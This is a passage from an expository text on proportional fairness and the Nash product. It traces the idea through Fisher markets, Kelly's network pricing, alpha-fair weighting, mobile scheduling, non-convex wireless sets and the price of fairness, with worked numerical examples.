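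Xu, Yang and Villa-Renteria (2021), in *Matching Markets*, present Eisenberg and Gale's result for a type of market that Irving Fisher described in 1891. Buyers with fixed budgets divide a fixed supply of goods and have no other use for their money. A buyer's utility is the sum of the amounts bought, each multiplied by that buyer's value per unit. (At the racetrack, each horse is a good that entitles its owner to the whole pool if the horse wins.) If B is a buyer's budget, the market equilibrium is the allocation that maximizes

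B₁ log u₁ + B₂ log u₂ + … + Bₙ log uₙ.

This is the logarithm of a weighted Nash product, with the budgets as weights and a disagreement point of zero.

To see why, suppose that buyer i values a good at v per unit. Giving this buyer slightly more of the good raises the sum by Bᵢv/uᵢ per unit. At the maximum, this rate must be the same for every buyer who receives some of the good and no higher for any other buyer, because otherwise moving some of the good between buyers would raise the sum. We can call this shared rate the good's price. Each good that the buyer receives then provides uᵢ/Bᵢ units of utility per unit of money, and no other good provides more. The buyer's bundle has a total value of uᵢ, so it costs Bᵢ/uᵢ times uᵢ, which equals the budget Bᵢ. Every buyer therefore has the best bundle they can afford. *Convex Program Duality, Fisher Markets, and Nash Social Welfare* (2016) derives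 the prices as the dual variables of the maximization problem, which measure how much the maximum sum would rise if slightly more of each good were available.

Nash's barter example has simple prices. Suppose someone pools Bill and Jack's nine objects and gives each man 264 tokens to buy them, whole or in part.

| Buyer | Purchases and prices | Utility | Tokens per unit of utility |
|---|---|---|---|
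| Bill | pen 110, knife 66, toy 44, box 44 | 24 | 11 |
| Jack | book 96, whip 48, bat 48, hat 48, ball 24 | 11 | 24 |

Bill does not want the ball, which would cost him 12 tokens per unit of utility, and Jack does not want the knife, which would cost him 33. They end up with the same objects as after Nash's trade, because that trade also has the largest product of final holdings. If Bill has 520 tokens and Jack has 260, the only change is that Bill buys the ball as well.

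Only an alpha of one, the logarithmic case, gives this result. If we used another alpha-fair function and gave each buyer a weight w, the same calculation would make the buyer's bundle cost w × u^(1 − alpha), where u is the buyer's utility. This amount equals w when alpha is one, but otherwise it depends on the utility the buyer ends up with, so it cannot generally match a budget set in advance.

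*Auction Algorithms for Market Equilibrium with Weak Gross Substitute Demands* (2019) credits Eisenberg with extending the theorem to all utilities that double when every quantity doubles. The theorem requires buyers to have no use for leftover money. If they can keep unspent money, their spending is no longer fixed, and *Convex Program Duality, Fisher Markets, and Nash Social Welfare* uses a different optimization problem.

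The outcome is only as fair as the budgets, since equal budgets lead to the ordinary Nash product and unequal ones favor buyers with more money. Xu and colleagues note that if a buyer is split into two who have the same tastes and share the original budget, together they purchase what the original buyer did.

### The percentage test

Kelly's definition concerns the rates at which a network's connections can send data. A set of rates x* is proportionally fair if the network can carry it and every other feasible set of rates x satisfies

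(x₁ − x₁*)/x₁* + … + (xₙ − xₙ*)/xₙ* ≤ 0.

Each term is one connection's percentage change. When two connections share a link with a capacity of 10, moving from rates of 5 and 5 to 6 and 4 gives changes of +20% and −20%, which sum to zero. Moving from 6 and 4 to 5 and 5 gives changes of −17% and +25%, which sum to +8%, so 6 and 4 is not proportionally fair.

Any rates that pass this test have the largest product. The line r − 1 touches the curve log r at r = 1 and lies above it everywhere else, so log r is never more than r − 1. Applying this to each ratio xᵢ/xᵢ* and adding up gives

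sum of log xᵢ − sum of log xᵢ* ≤ sum of (xᵢ − xᵢ*)/xᵢ* ≤ 0.

No other feasible rates therefore have a larger sum of logarithms.

The converse requires a convex feasible set. Suppose x* has the largest product, but moving to some feasible x would make the sum of the percentage changes positive. By convexity, the network could move a small fraction t of the way from x* to x. This would change the sum of the logarithms by t times the sum of the percentage changes, apart from a correction of order t². For a small enough t, the sum of the logarithms, and therefore the product, would rise, which contradicts the assumption.

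### Paying for capacity

Kelly wanted a network to share its capacity well without knowing how much each user values a faster connection. In his scheme, each user offers to pay an amount w per unit of time, and the network maximizes the sum of w log x over all users, where x is a user's rate. As in Fisher's market, this gives every full link a price, while links with spare capacity are free. For each unit of rate, a user pays the total price q of the links on their route, so a user who pays w gets a rate of w/q.

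Users can then choose their own weights. A user whose utility from a rate x is U(x), measured in money, picks the w that maximizes U(w/q) − w, and so buys capacity until another unit is worth exactly q. Users on the same route pay the same price, so an extra unit is worth the same to each of them, and moving capacity between them cannot raise total utility. Massoulié (2007), in *Structural Properties of Proportional Fairness*, explains that Kelly's scheme maximizes the sum of users' utilities across the whole network, although the network is given only the payments.

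For example, suppose that two users share a link, and that their utilities are 2 log x and 4√x.

| Capacity | Price per unit | First user pays | Second user pays | Rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 and 4 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 4 and 16 |

The first user always pays 2, but the second pays more when capacity is cheaper. The users' choices therefore determine the weights, which can change with the network.

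This makes the logarithm in Kelly's scheme compatible with a utilitarian aim. The rates are proportionally fair given the payments, and the payments lead to the largest total utility. But that total is measured in money, so a rich user's minor convenience can outweigh a poor user's urgent need. The argument also depends on each user treating the price as fixed, which is more realistic for a household than for a company that uses half of a link's capacity.

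Like Kalai, Kelly explained weights by replication. A user who pays m times as much as another counts as m identical sub-users who each pay the smaller amount. A user therefore gains nothing by splitting a payment among several connections. But if a network divides a link according to connections instead of payments, a user who opens three connections gets three quarters of the link when the only other user opens one.

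### Reaching the rates without a central planner

No single computer on the Internet knows every link and every connection. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, studied methods by which each sender adjusts its own rate. Under one rule, the sender's rate changes at a speed proportional to

w − x × q,

where q now measures the congestion signals from the links on the route. The rate rises steadily when there is no congestion, and congestion lowers it in proportion to its current level. It settles where x = w/q, the weighted proportionally fair rate. Kelly and colleagues proved that these methods are stable by showing that the network's overall score acts as a measure of progress toward the optimum.

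Mo and Walrand mention a finding by Hurley and colleagues that the result assumes signal strength does not depend on how fast the sender transmits. If faster senders receive proportionally more signals, the rates settle at a variant of proportional fairness.

Mo and Walrand designed a method that needs no signals from the network, because queueing delays can serve as prices. The number of a sender's packets waiting in queues equals the sender's rate multiplied by the time each packet waits. If each sender keeps p packets waiting, its rate is p divided by the queueing delay, just as its rate in Kelly's scheme is w divided by the price.

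In a simulation, five connections of different lengths shared a bottleneck. When all five had the same target for waiting packets, their throughputs ranged from 3,479 to 4,373, compared with 2,159 to 6,723 under TCP Reno, a standard version of the Internet's Transmission Control Protocol. Targets of 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 packets, a ratio of 1 : 3 : 5 : 7 : 9, produced throughputs in the ratio 1 : 2.7 : 4.4 : 6.3 : 8.0. One weakness of the method is that a sender has to know its delay without queues, which can change when its packets take a new route.

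Mo and Walrand also generalized Kelly's test. As in the alpha-fair test of Bill and Jack's trade, they divide each connection's change in rate by its old rate raised to the power alpha, then multiply the result by the connection's weight p. Rates are (p, alpha)-proportionally fair if no feasible change makes the sum of these terms positive. By their lemma, these are exactly the rates that maximize the alpha-fair sum with each term multiplied by its weight. We can prove this with the same two steps as for Kelly's test, using the tangent to the alpha-fair term in place of the line r − 1. They also proved that the rates approach max-min fairness as alpha grows.

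### One long route and many short ones

On a single link, every alpha above zero gives equal rates to connections with equal weights. Mo and Walrand point out that the choice of alpha starts to matter with several bottlenecks. Massoulié and Roberts's *Bandwidth sharing and admission control for elastic traffic* and Virtamo's *Fairness* illustrate this with a line of L links. One long connection crosses all of them, and each link also carries its own short connection.

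If every link has a capacity of 1 and the long connection's rate is x, each short connection can have 1 − x. A small increase in x raises the long connection's term by x^(−alpha) per unit and lowers each of the L short connections' terms by (1 − x)^(−alpha). Setting the gain equal to the total loss gives

x = 1/(1 + L^(1/alpha)).

| Alpha | Long connection's rate with 2 links | Long connection's rate with 10 links |
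|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 0.414 | 0.240 |
| without bound | 0.500 | 0.500 |

With two links and alpha equal to one, the rates are 1/3 for the long connection and 2/3 for each short one. Raising the long connection's rate by 0.01 would increase it by 3% and reduce each short connection's rate by 1.5%. At the max-min rates of one half each, lowering the long connection's rate by 0.01 would reduce it by 2% and let each short connection's rate rise by 2%, so those rates fail Kelly's test.

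Link prices help explain the unequal rates. At the proportionally fair rates, each link has a price of 1.5 per unit of capacity. A short connection pays 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. The long connection needs capacity on two links for every unit of data it sends, so it pays 3 × 1/3 = 1. All three connections therefore pay the same amount, but the long one gets half the rate of a short one.

Mo and Walrand call it "a matter of controversy" which rates are fair in such a network. With 10 links, proportional fairness gives the long connection a tenth of each short connection's rate. This is reasonable if the connections belong to customers who should pay for what they use. It is harder to defend to a rural school that needs the same video lessons as a city school but is 10 links away from the server.

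The proportionally fair rates also depend on how congested each link is. If the two links have capacities of 1 and 2, the rates are about 0.42 for the long connection, 0.58 for the short connection on the smaller link, and 1.58 for the short connection on the larger link. The price is 1.73 on the smaller link and 0.63 on the larger one. As the larger link's capacity grows, its price falls toward zero and the long connection's rate rises toward one half.

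### Weights on the line

If the long connection has a weight of w₀ and the short ones have weights of w₁ and w₂, the proportionally fair rate for the long connection on two unit links is

w₀/(w₀ + w₁ + w₂).

Raising w₁ from 1 to 3 while the other weights stay at 1 lowers the long connection's rate from 1/3 to 1/5. Both short connections rise from 2/3 to 4/5, although only one has a larger weight. The larger weight raises the first link's price, so the long connection slows down. This frees capacity on the second link, where the price falls from 1.5 to 1.25. A party can therefore benefit from another's larger weight if the two compete with the same third party but not with each other.

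A weight can also offset the disadvantage of a long route. Giving the long connection a weight of 2 makes all three rates equal, as under the max-min rule. But the weight would have to change if the links had different capacities or the route had a different length. An operator who wants equal rates would do better to choose a high alpha than to calculate a weight for each connection.

### Two ways to place a weight

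When alpha is not one, the effect of a weight depends on where it goes in the formula. Mo and Walrand multiply a connection's term by w. On a single link, the rates are then proportional to w^(1/alpha), because w × x^(−alpha) must be the same for every connection. If we multiply the term by w^alpha instead, the rates are proportional to w. The table shows the share of a link that goes to a connection with weight 4 when the only other connection has weight 1.

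| Alpha | Term multiplied by w | Term multiplied by w^alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 80% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 67% | 80% |
| without bound | 50% | 80% |

Multiplying by w^alpha is appropriate when the weight is a number of people or connections. If n connections share a total rate x equally, each gets x/n, and the sum of their terms is

n × (x/n)^(1 − alpha)/(1 − alpha) = n^alpha × x^(1 − alpha)/(1 − alpha).

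Kelly's sub-users thus lead to the factor w^alpha, which equals w when alpha is one. *Network iso-elasticity and weighted α-fairness* (Borst, Walton and Zwart, 2012) uses both kinds of weight in one formula. Each route's term has a factor n^alpha, where n is the number of connections on the route, and a separate factor w for the priority of each connection.

They give the example of TCP, which corresponds to an alpha of 2 and a factor w of 1/T², where T is the round-trip time of a packet and its acknowledgment. Since rates are proportional to w^(1/alpha), a connection's rate on a single link is proportional to 1/T. Doubling the round-trip time therefore halves the rate, whereas it would cut the rate to a quarter if rates were proportional to w itself.

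A high alpha also makes the factor w nearly useless. If a hospital's connection has a weight of 4 because its traffic is urgent, this weight has no effect in the max-min limit. Replacing w with w^alpha preserves its effect, because the rule then approaches one that maximizes the lowest value of x/w, and the hospital keeps its 80%.

### Feasible sets that are not convex

If the set of possible rates is not convex, the outcome with the largest product may not be proportionally fair by Kelly's definition. For example, two connections might be able to have rates of 5 and 5 or of 12 and 2, on a network that cannot alternate between the two options. The products are 25 and 24. Moving from 5 and 5 to 12 and 2 changes the rates by +140% and −60%, while moving back changes them by −58% and +150%. Both sums are positive, so neither option is proportionally fair. If the network could alternate, spending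 equal time on each option would give average rates of 8.5 and 3.5, with a product of 29.75.

Ties can also occur, but they matter less if we are only comparing given outcomes. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) uses the product to score solutions an algorithm has already found. It notes that scoring does not need a convex set, because the product still rises whenever one positive utility rises and none falls.

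Boche and Schubert (2009), in *Nash Bargaining and Proportional Fairness for Wireless Systems*, studied a case where non-convex sets arise naturally. They measured each user's utility by the ratio of the received signal to interference from other users. The usual argument for convexity, that users can take turns, does not work for this ratio because a phone that alternates between excellent and terrible reception does not have a steady connection of average quality.

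They showed that a weaker condition can replace convexity. A set is log-convex if it becomes convex when we replace every utility with its logarithm. Such a set contains the geometric mean of any two of its points, taken separately for each party. For example, suppose that the feasible utilities are those that satisfy

√u₁ + √u₂ ≤ 4.

The points (9, 1) and (1, 9) are feasible, and so is their geometric mean, (3, 3), but their midpoint, (5, 5), is not. The largest feasible product is 16, which occurs only at (4, 4).

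Boche and Schubert proved that the point with the largest product is unique if such a point exists and the set of logarithms is strictly convex, meaning that its boundary has no relevant straight stretches. They build on an earlier proof that maximizing the product is still the only rule that satisfies Nash's axioms on bounded sets of this kind. But Kelly's original test does not work on these sets. Moving from (4, 4) to (9, 1), for example, changes the utilities by +125% and −75%, a sum of +50%. On such a set, "proportionally fair" can therefore only mean having the largest sum of logarithms, which is how Boche and Schubert use the term.

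Without the strictness condition, the rule may not pick a single point. Suppose that two transmitters interfere only with each other, with no other noise and no limit on power. Raising one transmitter's power relative to the other's multiplies its own signal-to-interference ratio by some factor and divides the other's by the same factor. Every choice of powers then gives the same product, so the rule cannot choose among them. Boche and Schubert found that in larger systems, whether a unique best point exists depends on which users interfere with which others.

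### Guaranteed rates as a disagreement point

Some engineers were using Nash's theory before Kelly named his criterion. In *A Game Theoretic Framework for Bandwidth Allocation and Pricing in Broadband Networks* (2000), Yaïche, Mazumdar and Rosenberg credit a 1991 paper by Mazumdar and colleagues with first proposing Nash's solution for data networks. They also show that Kelly's proportionally fair rates are a Nash bargaining solution. In *On the Fairness of Rate Allocation in Gaussian Multiple Access Channel* (2006), Shum and Sung specify that the proportionally fair rates and the Nash solution coincide when the disagreement point is zero.

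Yaïche and colleagues set the disagreement point at the minimum rates a network guarantees its users. Suppose two users share a capacity of 10, and the first is guaranteed at least 4 while the second has no guarantee. The network maximizes (x₁ − 4) × x₂, which gives the first user 7 and the second 3. Each user gets the guaranteed minimum, if any, plus half of the remaining 6.

Treating the guarantee as a constraint would give a different result. Rates of 5 and 5 have the largest product and satisfy the requirement that the first user get at least 4, so the guarantee would have no effect. With a guaranteed minimum of 6, treating it as a constraint would give 6 and 4, while using it as the disagreement point would give 8 and 2. A contract that promises a minimum rate should therefore specify whether that rate is a floor or a starting point for sharing the rest.

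In Yaïche and colleagues' pricing scheme, users can also have peak rates and budgets, and the budgets are weights on the rates above the minimum. If the first user in the example has a budget of 2 and the second a budget of 1, the remaining 6 units divide into 4 and 2, and the rates are 8 and 2. If the first user's peak rate is 6, the rates are 6 and 4 and the price is 0.25 per unit, so the first user pays 0.5 for the 2 units above the minimum. The network may add a fixed charge for access. Users never pay more than their budgets for capacity above the minimum, and they pay nothing for it when their links have spare capacity.

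Guaranteed minimums are a weaker kind of disagreement point than Bill and Jack's possessions. Bill keeps his bat if the barter fails, whether or not Jack agrees, but a minimum rate is a promise by the operator. Calling it a disagreement point does not show that the user deserves an equal share of the remaining capacity.

Shum and Sung give an example with a physical fallback, in which several phones send data to one base station. Suppose there are two phones, and the first can send at most 1 unit, the second at most 3, and the two together at most 3.5. Capacity can be shifted between the phones one for one, so proportional fairness and the max-min rule both choose the most equal efficient division, which is 1 and 2.5. If the phones do not cooperate, the base station has to treat each phone's signal as noise when it decodes the other's, and the phones can send 0.5 and 2.5. With these fallbacks,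 Nash's solution gives them 0.75 and 2.75.

Yaïche and colleagues also objected to building a network around utility functions, which engineers know only roughly. They used rates instead, because a network can measure them. But this weakens the case for the Nash product, because rates have a common unit and a natural zero, so the operator can use any alpha. Scale invariance matters more when the rates represent benefits that the operator cannot compare, such as the value of a call to one user and the value of a film to another.

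Massoulié offers another reason to choose an alpha of one, based on how a network performs as users come and go. Under any alpha-fair rule, the number of waiting users does not grow indefinitely as long as the average traffic fits within the network's capacity (at least when file sizes follow an exponential distribution), so stability is not a reason to prefer a particular alpha. A stricter requirement is that the typical number of users should depend only on the average size of their files, not on the mix of large and small ones. This makes capacity easier to plan, because the mix is hard to predict. Massoulié found a slightly modified version of proportional fairness that has this property exactly, and a rough calculation suggests that the two versions behave alike when there are many users.

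### Scheduling mobile phones

The best-known use of proportional fairness is in mobile networks. A base station selects which phone to serve many times a second, and the rate each phone could get varies with its reception. Engineers at Qualcomm introduced the proportional-fair scheduler around 2000 for third-generation networks. It serves the phone with the highest R/T, where R is the rate the phone could get now and T is its recent average rate.

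Serving a phone raises its average rate, T, by an amount proportional to R, the rate it can currently receive, so the logarithm of T rises roughly in proportion to R/T. The scheduler therefore adds the most to the sum of the logarithms by serving the phone with the highest R/T. The base station does not need to predict anyone's reception or solve an optimization problem for the whole day.

Suppose Ann is close to the base station and Ben is far away. In odd time slots, Ann could get a rate of 8 and Ben a rate of 1. In even slots, Ann could get 4 and Ben 2.

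| Rule | Ann's average rate | Ben's average rate |
|---|---|---|
| highest total | 6 | 0 |
| proportional fairness | 4 | 1 |
| equal time, ignoring reception | 3 | 0.75 |
| max-min | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The proportional-fair scheduler serves Ann in the odd slots and Ben in the even ones. In an odd slot, R/T is 8/4 = 2 for Ann and 1/1 = 1 for Ben, while in an even slot it is 1 for Ann and 2 for Ben. Both get a third more than if the base station gave them equal time regardless of reception, because each is served when their own reception is relatively good.

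Scale invariance has a practical benefit. If Ann moves closer and all her possible rates double, her average doubles too, so her R/T does not change. She gets twice the data in the same time slots, and Ben loses nothing. Under the max-min rule, Ann would give up some of her slots to Ben, so he would share in her improvement. Which rule is fairer depends on whether people are entitled to equal service or to equal time on the network.

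A base station can also average over a longer period, which lets it wait for better reception before serving a phone, but the user may notice the pause. The rule treats two phones as equally well served if their averages match, even if one user is downloading a file overnight and the other is on a video call.

### Rules that scale with the network

Borst and colleagues asked which welfare functions suit a network that keeps growing. They considered functions that average a utility over all connections, each utility being an increasing, strictly concave function of the connection's rate. They required the ranking of any two network states to stay the same when all the rates in both are multiplied by the same number. They proved that only weighted alpha-fair functions, up to an added constant, satisfy this condition.

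Combining two groups of connections averages their scores, both before and after the rates change. Multiplying every rate by a number a can therefore only multiply the scores by a constant and add another constant. The slope of each utility function at a × x is then a fixed multiple of its slope at x, and for this to hold for every a, the slope must be a power of x. A similar argument gives Atkinson's family of welfare functions for incomes.

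A weaker condition applies only to the allocated rates and requires every route's rate to double when all capacities double. Borst and colleagues proved that this condition also leads to the weighted alpha-fair family, provided that every link carries some local traffic. Neither theorem determines alpha or the weights, so proportional fairness satisfies the conditions no better than other members of the family.

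They conclude that a protocol meant to last through proportional growth should use a weighted alpha-fair rule. This is convincing for file downloads, where doubling the capacity can halve everyone's waiting time, but less so for phone calls, which need a certain rate and gain little beyond it. Guaranteed minimums violate the condition unless they grow with the network. If the first user is guaranteed at least 4, Yaïche and colleagues' rule divides a capacity of 10 into 7 and 3, and a capacity of 20 into 12 and 8, so the first user's share falls from 70% to 60%.

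## What proportional fairness costs in total utility, 2010 to 2026

When utilities share a common unit, an operator can use any alpha, and can choose one by comparing how much total utility each value gives up. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, define the price of fairness as the gap between the largest possible total and the total under a fair rule, divided by the largest possible total. In the line network with two links of capacity 1, the largest total is 2, which requires shutting out the long connection. The proportionally fair rates of 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3 total 1.67, so the price of fairness is 17%. Max-min fairness gives each connection 1/2, for a total of 1.5 and a price of 25%.

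### The worst cases

Suppose that the feasible set is convex and compact, and that every party's largest possible utility is 1. Bertsimas and colleagues proved that with n parties the price is at most

1 − (2√n − 1)/n  for proportional fairness,

1 − 4n/(n + 1)²  for max-min fairness.

The max-min bound is exact for every n, but the proportional fairness bound is exact only when √n is a whole number. A 2025 manuscript, *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, gives the exact figure for other values of n.

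| Parties | Proportional fairness, 2011 bound | Proportional fairness, exact | Max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 36.0% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 30.0% | 44.4% |
| 9 | 44.4% | 44.4% | 64.0% |
| 100 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 96.1% |

The square root comes from Kelly's percentage test. If u* is the proportionally fair outcome, the ratios uⱼ/uⱼ* add up to at most n for every feasible u. When party j gets its maximum of 1, its ratio is 1/uⱼ*, which can't exceed n, so every party gets at least 1/n under u*.

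Now suppose that the outcome with the largest total gives m parties 1 each and the rest nothing. The test then says that 1/uⱼ* adds up to at most n over those m parties, which means they get at least m/n each on average under proportional fairness. The other n − m parties get at least 1/n each. Dividing the sum of these amounts by the largest total, m, gives the fraction of it that proportional fairness keeps, which is at least

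m/n + 1/m − 1/n.

The first term is large when the efficient outcome has many winners, and the second is large when it has few. The fraction is smallest in between, at m = √n, where it equals 2/√n − 1/n. With 100 parties, the largest total can be 5.3 times the fair one. The full proof also covers efficient outcomes that give some party a utility between 0 and 1.

A network with k links of capacity 1 reaches the bound if each link carries one short connection and k² − k long connections cross all the links. A two-link network has two connections of each kind. Proportional fairness gives the short ones 1/2 each and the long ones 1/4 each, for a total of 1.5 out of a possible 2. With ten links and 90 long connections, the total is 1.9 out of a possible 10. The loss is this large because there are so many long connections, and with only one long connection on the same ten links it would be 8%.

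When √n isn't a whole number, the 2011 bound is slightly too high because, in the worst case, the outcome with the largest total utility would give some party only part of its maximum. To reach the bound, that party's utility under proportional fairness would have to equal both 1/√n and 1/n, which is impossible. For two parties, the true worst case has one unit of a resource to divide, and each unit of utility requires 0.732 units of the resource for the first party and 1 for the second. Proportional fairness gives them utilities of 0.683 and 0.5, while the largest total comes from utilities of 1 and 0.268.

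Both bounds depend on convexity. If two people must choose among utilities of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.01, 0.01) without using a lottery, maximizing the product leads to the last option, where total utility is 98% below the maximum.

They also depend on equal maxima. Suppose two people share a resource that would be worth 100 to the first person alone and 1 to the second. Proportional fairness gives each of them half, for a total utility of 50.5, so the loss is 49.5% of the maximum total instead of at most 6.7%. The manuscript proves that 49.5% is the largest possible loss for these maxima. The loss is largest when one party's maximum is far above everyone else's, and with n parties it can then approach 1 − 1/n of the maximum total.

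### Choosing alpha by its price

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, extended the bound to every positive alpha. With equal maxima, the fraction of the total that the rule keeps is at least the smallest value, for x between 1 and n, of

(x^(1 + 1/alpha) + n − x) / (x^(1 + 1/alpha) + x(n − x)).

When alpha is one, this simplifies to x/n + 1/x − 1/n, the expression from the argument above. They also bounded the opposite loss, which they call the price of efficiency: the percentage by which the lowest utility falls short of what the max-min rule would guarantee.

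| Alpha | Largest loss of total, 4 parties | Largest loss of total, 100 parties | Largest loss for the worst-off, 4 parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 64% | 83% |
| 1 | 25% | 81% | 56% |
| 2 | 30% | 90% | 32% |
| without bound | 36% | 96% | 0% |

The bound on lost total utility changes smoothly as alpha passes through 1, the value that gives proportional fairness. With four parties, raising alpha from 0.9 to 1.1 raises the bound from 24.1% to 25.8%. For large numbers of parties n, the guaranteed fraction of the maximum total shrinks in proportion to n^(−alpha/(1 + alpha)), and this exponent also changes smoothly with alpha.

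The last column matters because proportional fairness can leave someone badly off even when it doesn't reduce total utility. Suppose four people share one unit of a resource, and each person's utility is capped at 1. Three of them need a quarter of a unit for each unit of utility, and the fourth needs a whole unit. Proportional fairness gives them utilities of 1, 1, 1 and 0.25, and their sum, 3.25, is the largest possible. The max-min rule would give each of them 0.57.

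Bertsimas and colleagues suggest two ways to use these numbers. A manager can set a limit on one loss and then minimize the other. To limit the loss of total utility to 20% with four parties, they recommend an alpha of about 1 in one place and about 0.5 in another. The formula gives just under 0.6, and an alpha of 1 could lose 25%. Alternatively, the manager can choose the alpha that makes the two worst-case losses equal, which is near 2 for four parties.

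The second method is hard to justify. A 30% loss of total utility and a 30% loss for the worst-off person are not equally bad just because the percentages match. The result also depends on the size of the group, n. The guaranteed fraction of the worst-off person's utility shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/alpha), so as the group grows, the balancing value of alpha approaches about 1.62, the solution of alpha/(1 + alpha) = 1/alpha. A hospital using this method would become less averse to inequality because it had admitted more patients, which would be odd.

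### A fairness part and an efficiency part

Lan, Kao and colleagues (2010), in *An axiomatic theory of fairness in network resource allocation*, started from five axioms for measuring how fairly a resource is divided. The family of measures they derived includes alpha-fairness, entropy and Jain's index, a common measure of equality in networks. Joe-Wong, Sen and colleagues (2012), in *Multi-Resource Allocation*, write the family as a product of two parts. One part depends only on each party's share of the total, and the other is the total raised to a power. Alpha-fairness corresponds to

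(sum of shares^(1 − alpha))^(1/alpha) × total^((1 − alpha)/alpha),

with a minus sign in front when alpha is above one. At alpha equal to one, this formula gives every outcome the same score, so proportional fairness appears only as a limit. After a change of scale that preserves the ranking, the limit is

geometric mean of utilities = total utility × geometric mean of the shares.

Utilities of 5 and 5 have a total of 10 and a fairness factor of 0.5, which multiply to a score of 5. Utilities of 12 and 3 have a total of 15 and a fairness factor of 0.4, for a score of 6. The second outcome wins because its total is 50% larger, while its fairness factor is only 20% smaller. Atkinson's formula, mean income times one minus the inequality index, splits the rest of the alpha-fair family in the same way.

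The wider family lets an operator change the power on total utility separately from alpha. In the geometric-mean version, the Nash product uses a power of one. An operator who finds that proportional fairness gives up too much total utility can raise the power, say to two, instead of lowering alpha. Lowering the power is riskier because an outcome can then score worse even though someone gains and nobody loses. With a power of 1/4, for example, utilities of 1 and 1 score 0.59, while 1 and 9 score only 0.53. This can happen with any power below one if the group is large enough. The Nash product therefore puts as much emphasis on equal shares as its fairness part allows without ever penalizing such a gain.

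This helps to interpret alpha but not to choose its value. Joe-Wong and colleagues asked 143 people to rank ways of dividing a data center's resources. They tended to fall into two groups, one that put efficiency first and another that put fairness first. An alpha chosen to fit the average answer might suit neither group.

### Learning which option is best

The bounds so far assume that the decision-maker knows the value of every option. In a bandit problem, a learner chooses repeatedly among k options with unknown average payoffs. If each choice affects a different person, as in a clinical trial, the first patients are more likely than later ones to get a worse treatment, because the learner does not yet know what works.

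Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, apply Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent to the patients' expected payoffs and measure how far it falls below the payoff of the best option. This is a shortfall in fair welfare, not a loss of total utility, so the percentages above do not apply to it. With T patients, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the smallest shortfall that a learner can guarantee is proportional to

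√(k/T)  for alpha from 1 to 2,

√(k^(alpha − 1)/T)  for alpha above 2.

The first rate is the same as when only the average payoff matters, so proportional fairness among patients doesn't make the problem harder in this sense. An alpha of 3 does make it harder, and with 100 options it requires about 100 times as many patients to reach the same shortfall.

To see why the threshold is at 2, suppose only one of the k options works. The first patients each have a 1/k chance of getting it, and a loss that severe counts about k^(alpha − 1) times as much as an ordinary one. The number of patients in this early stage does not depend on k, while the whole search takes a number proportional to k, most of whom have better chances. The early losses therefore outweigh the rest only if k^(alpha − 1) is larger than k, which requires an alpha above 2.

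Earlier methods tried all the options equally often at first, and the guaranteed limit on their shortfall grew in proportion to k^(alpha/2). Sarkar and colleagues put the options in a random order and try the ones near the front more often. Once they have good evidence that an option has a positive payoff, they alternate it with the riskier trials to protect patients while the search continues.

These results are based on each patient's expected payoff before the treatment is chosen at random. A patient who receives a useless treatment is still credited with the chance of getting the good one, which may not satisfy someone who cares about how patients actually fare.

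### Measured losses from flight delays

Bertsimas and colleagues tested alpha-fairness on a problem facing the US Federal Aviation Administration. When bad weather reduces capacity, the agency assigns landing and takeoff slots in the order of the original schedule. Researchers had proposed schedules that would cut total delay by about 10%, but the agency had adopted none of them, partly because some airlines might gain nothing.

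The study used about 4,000 flights by four airlines on each of two days with severe weather. An airline's utility was the delay it saved compared with the existing method, measured in minutes of either flight delay or passenger delay. The table gives the price of fairness.

| Rule | Flight delay, May 2005 | Flight delay, July 2006 | Passenger delay, May 2005 | Passenger delay, July 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
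| alpha = 0.5 | 5.0% | 4.9% | 14.2% | 15.3% |
| proportional fairness | 6.6% | 5.2% | 22.7% | 21.3% |
| alpha = 2 | 7.6% | 5.6% | 26.8% | 24.2% |
| max-min | 8.5% | 5.6% | 30.9% | 26.7% |

On the day in May, the schedule that maximized the total savings cut the four airlines' flight delays by 0, 990, 990 and 2,250 minutes. Proportional fairness cut them by 893, 923, 923 and 1,215 minutes. The 7% reduction in total savings seems modest, given that the first airline also benefits.

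The worst case for four parties with equal maxima is a 25% loss in total utility, so the bound greatly overstates the loss for flight delay. It is closer for passenger delay, where two airlines' maxima were about 1.6 times the others'. This raises the exact bound to 34%, and the measured losses were 21% to 23%. Bertsimas and colleagues still prefer to choose alpha from the worst case, because airlines would argue over which past days to use as evidence. This is a good reason to agree on alpha in advance, but an agency that used only the bound might reject a fair schedule that would have reduced total utility very little.

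### The price depends on the unit

The two ways of measuring delay also reveal a problem with the price of fairness. On the day in May, two of the airlines carried about 84 passengers per flight and the other two carried about 135, so switching from flight minutes to passenger minutes multiplies each airline's utility by about 84 or 135. Because the Nash product is scale invariant, the proportionally fair schedule should not change, and it barely does. The first airline saves 893 minutes of flight delay under one measure and about 904 under the other. Under the max-min rule, its saving rises from 968 minutes to about 1,185.

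Yet the price of proportional fairness more than triples, from 7% to 23%, for almost the same schedule, because the price compares sums.

Nash's barter example has the same problem. In the original numbers, his trade gives Bill and Jack a total gain of 17, which is 6% below the maximum of 18. If we measure Jack's utility in a unit one tenth the size, the same trade is 27% below the maximum. The shortfall can reach 41% in other units, and it is zero in the units Nash used for his proof.

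Setting every party's maximum to 1 removes this freedom, but only by convention. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* considers this appropriate when utilities only represent preferences, and inappropriate when they measure something comparable, such as years of life, delays or money. But if utilities only represent preferences, it isn't clear what a 6.7% loss in their total means, because nobody has shown that Bill's best possible outcome is worth as much as Jack's.

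Calculating how much total utility is lost by maximizing the Nash product requires a common unit for the parties' benefits. An aviation agency can calculate the loss if it accepts passenger minutes as that unit, but a mediator who cannot compare the parties' benefits cannot.

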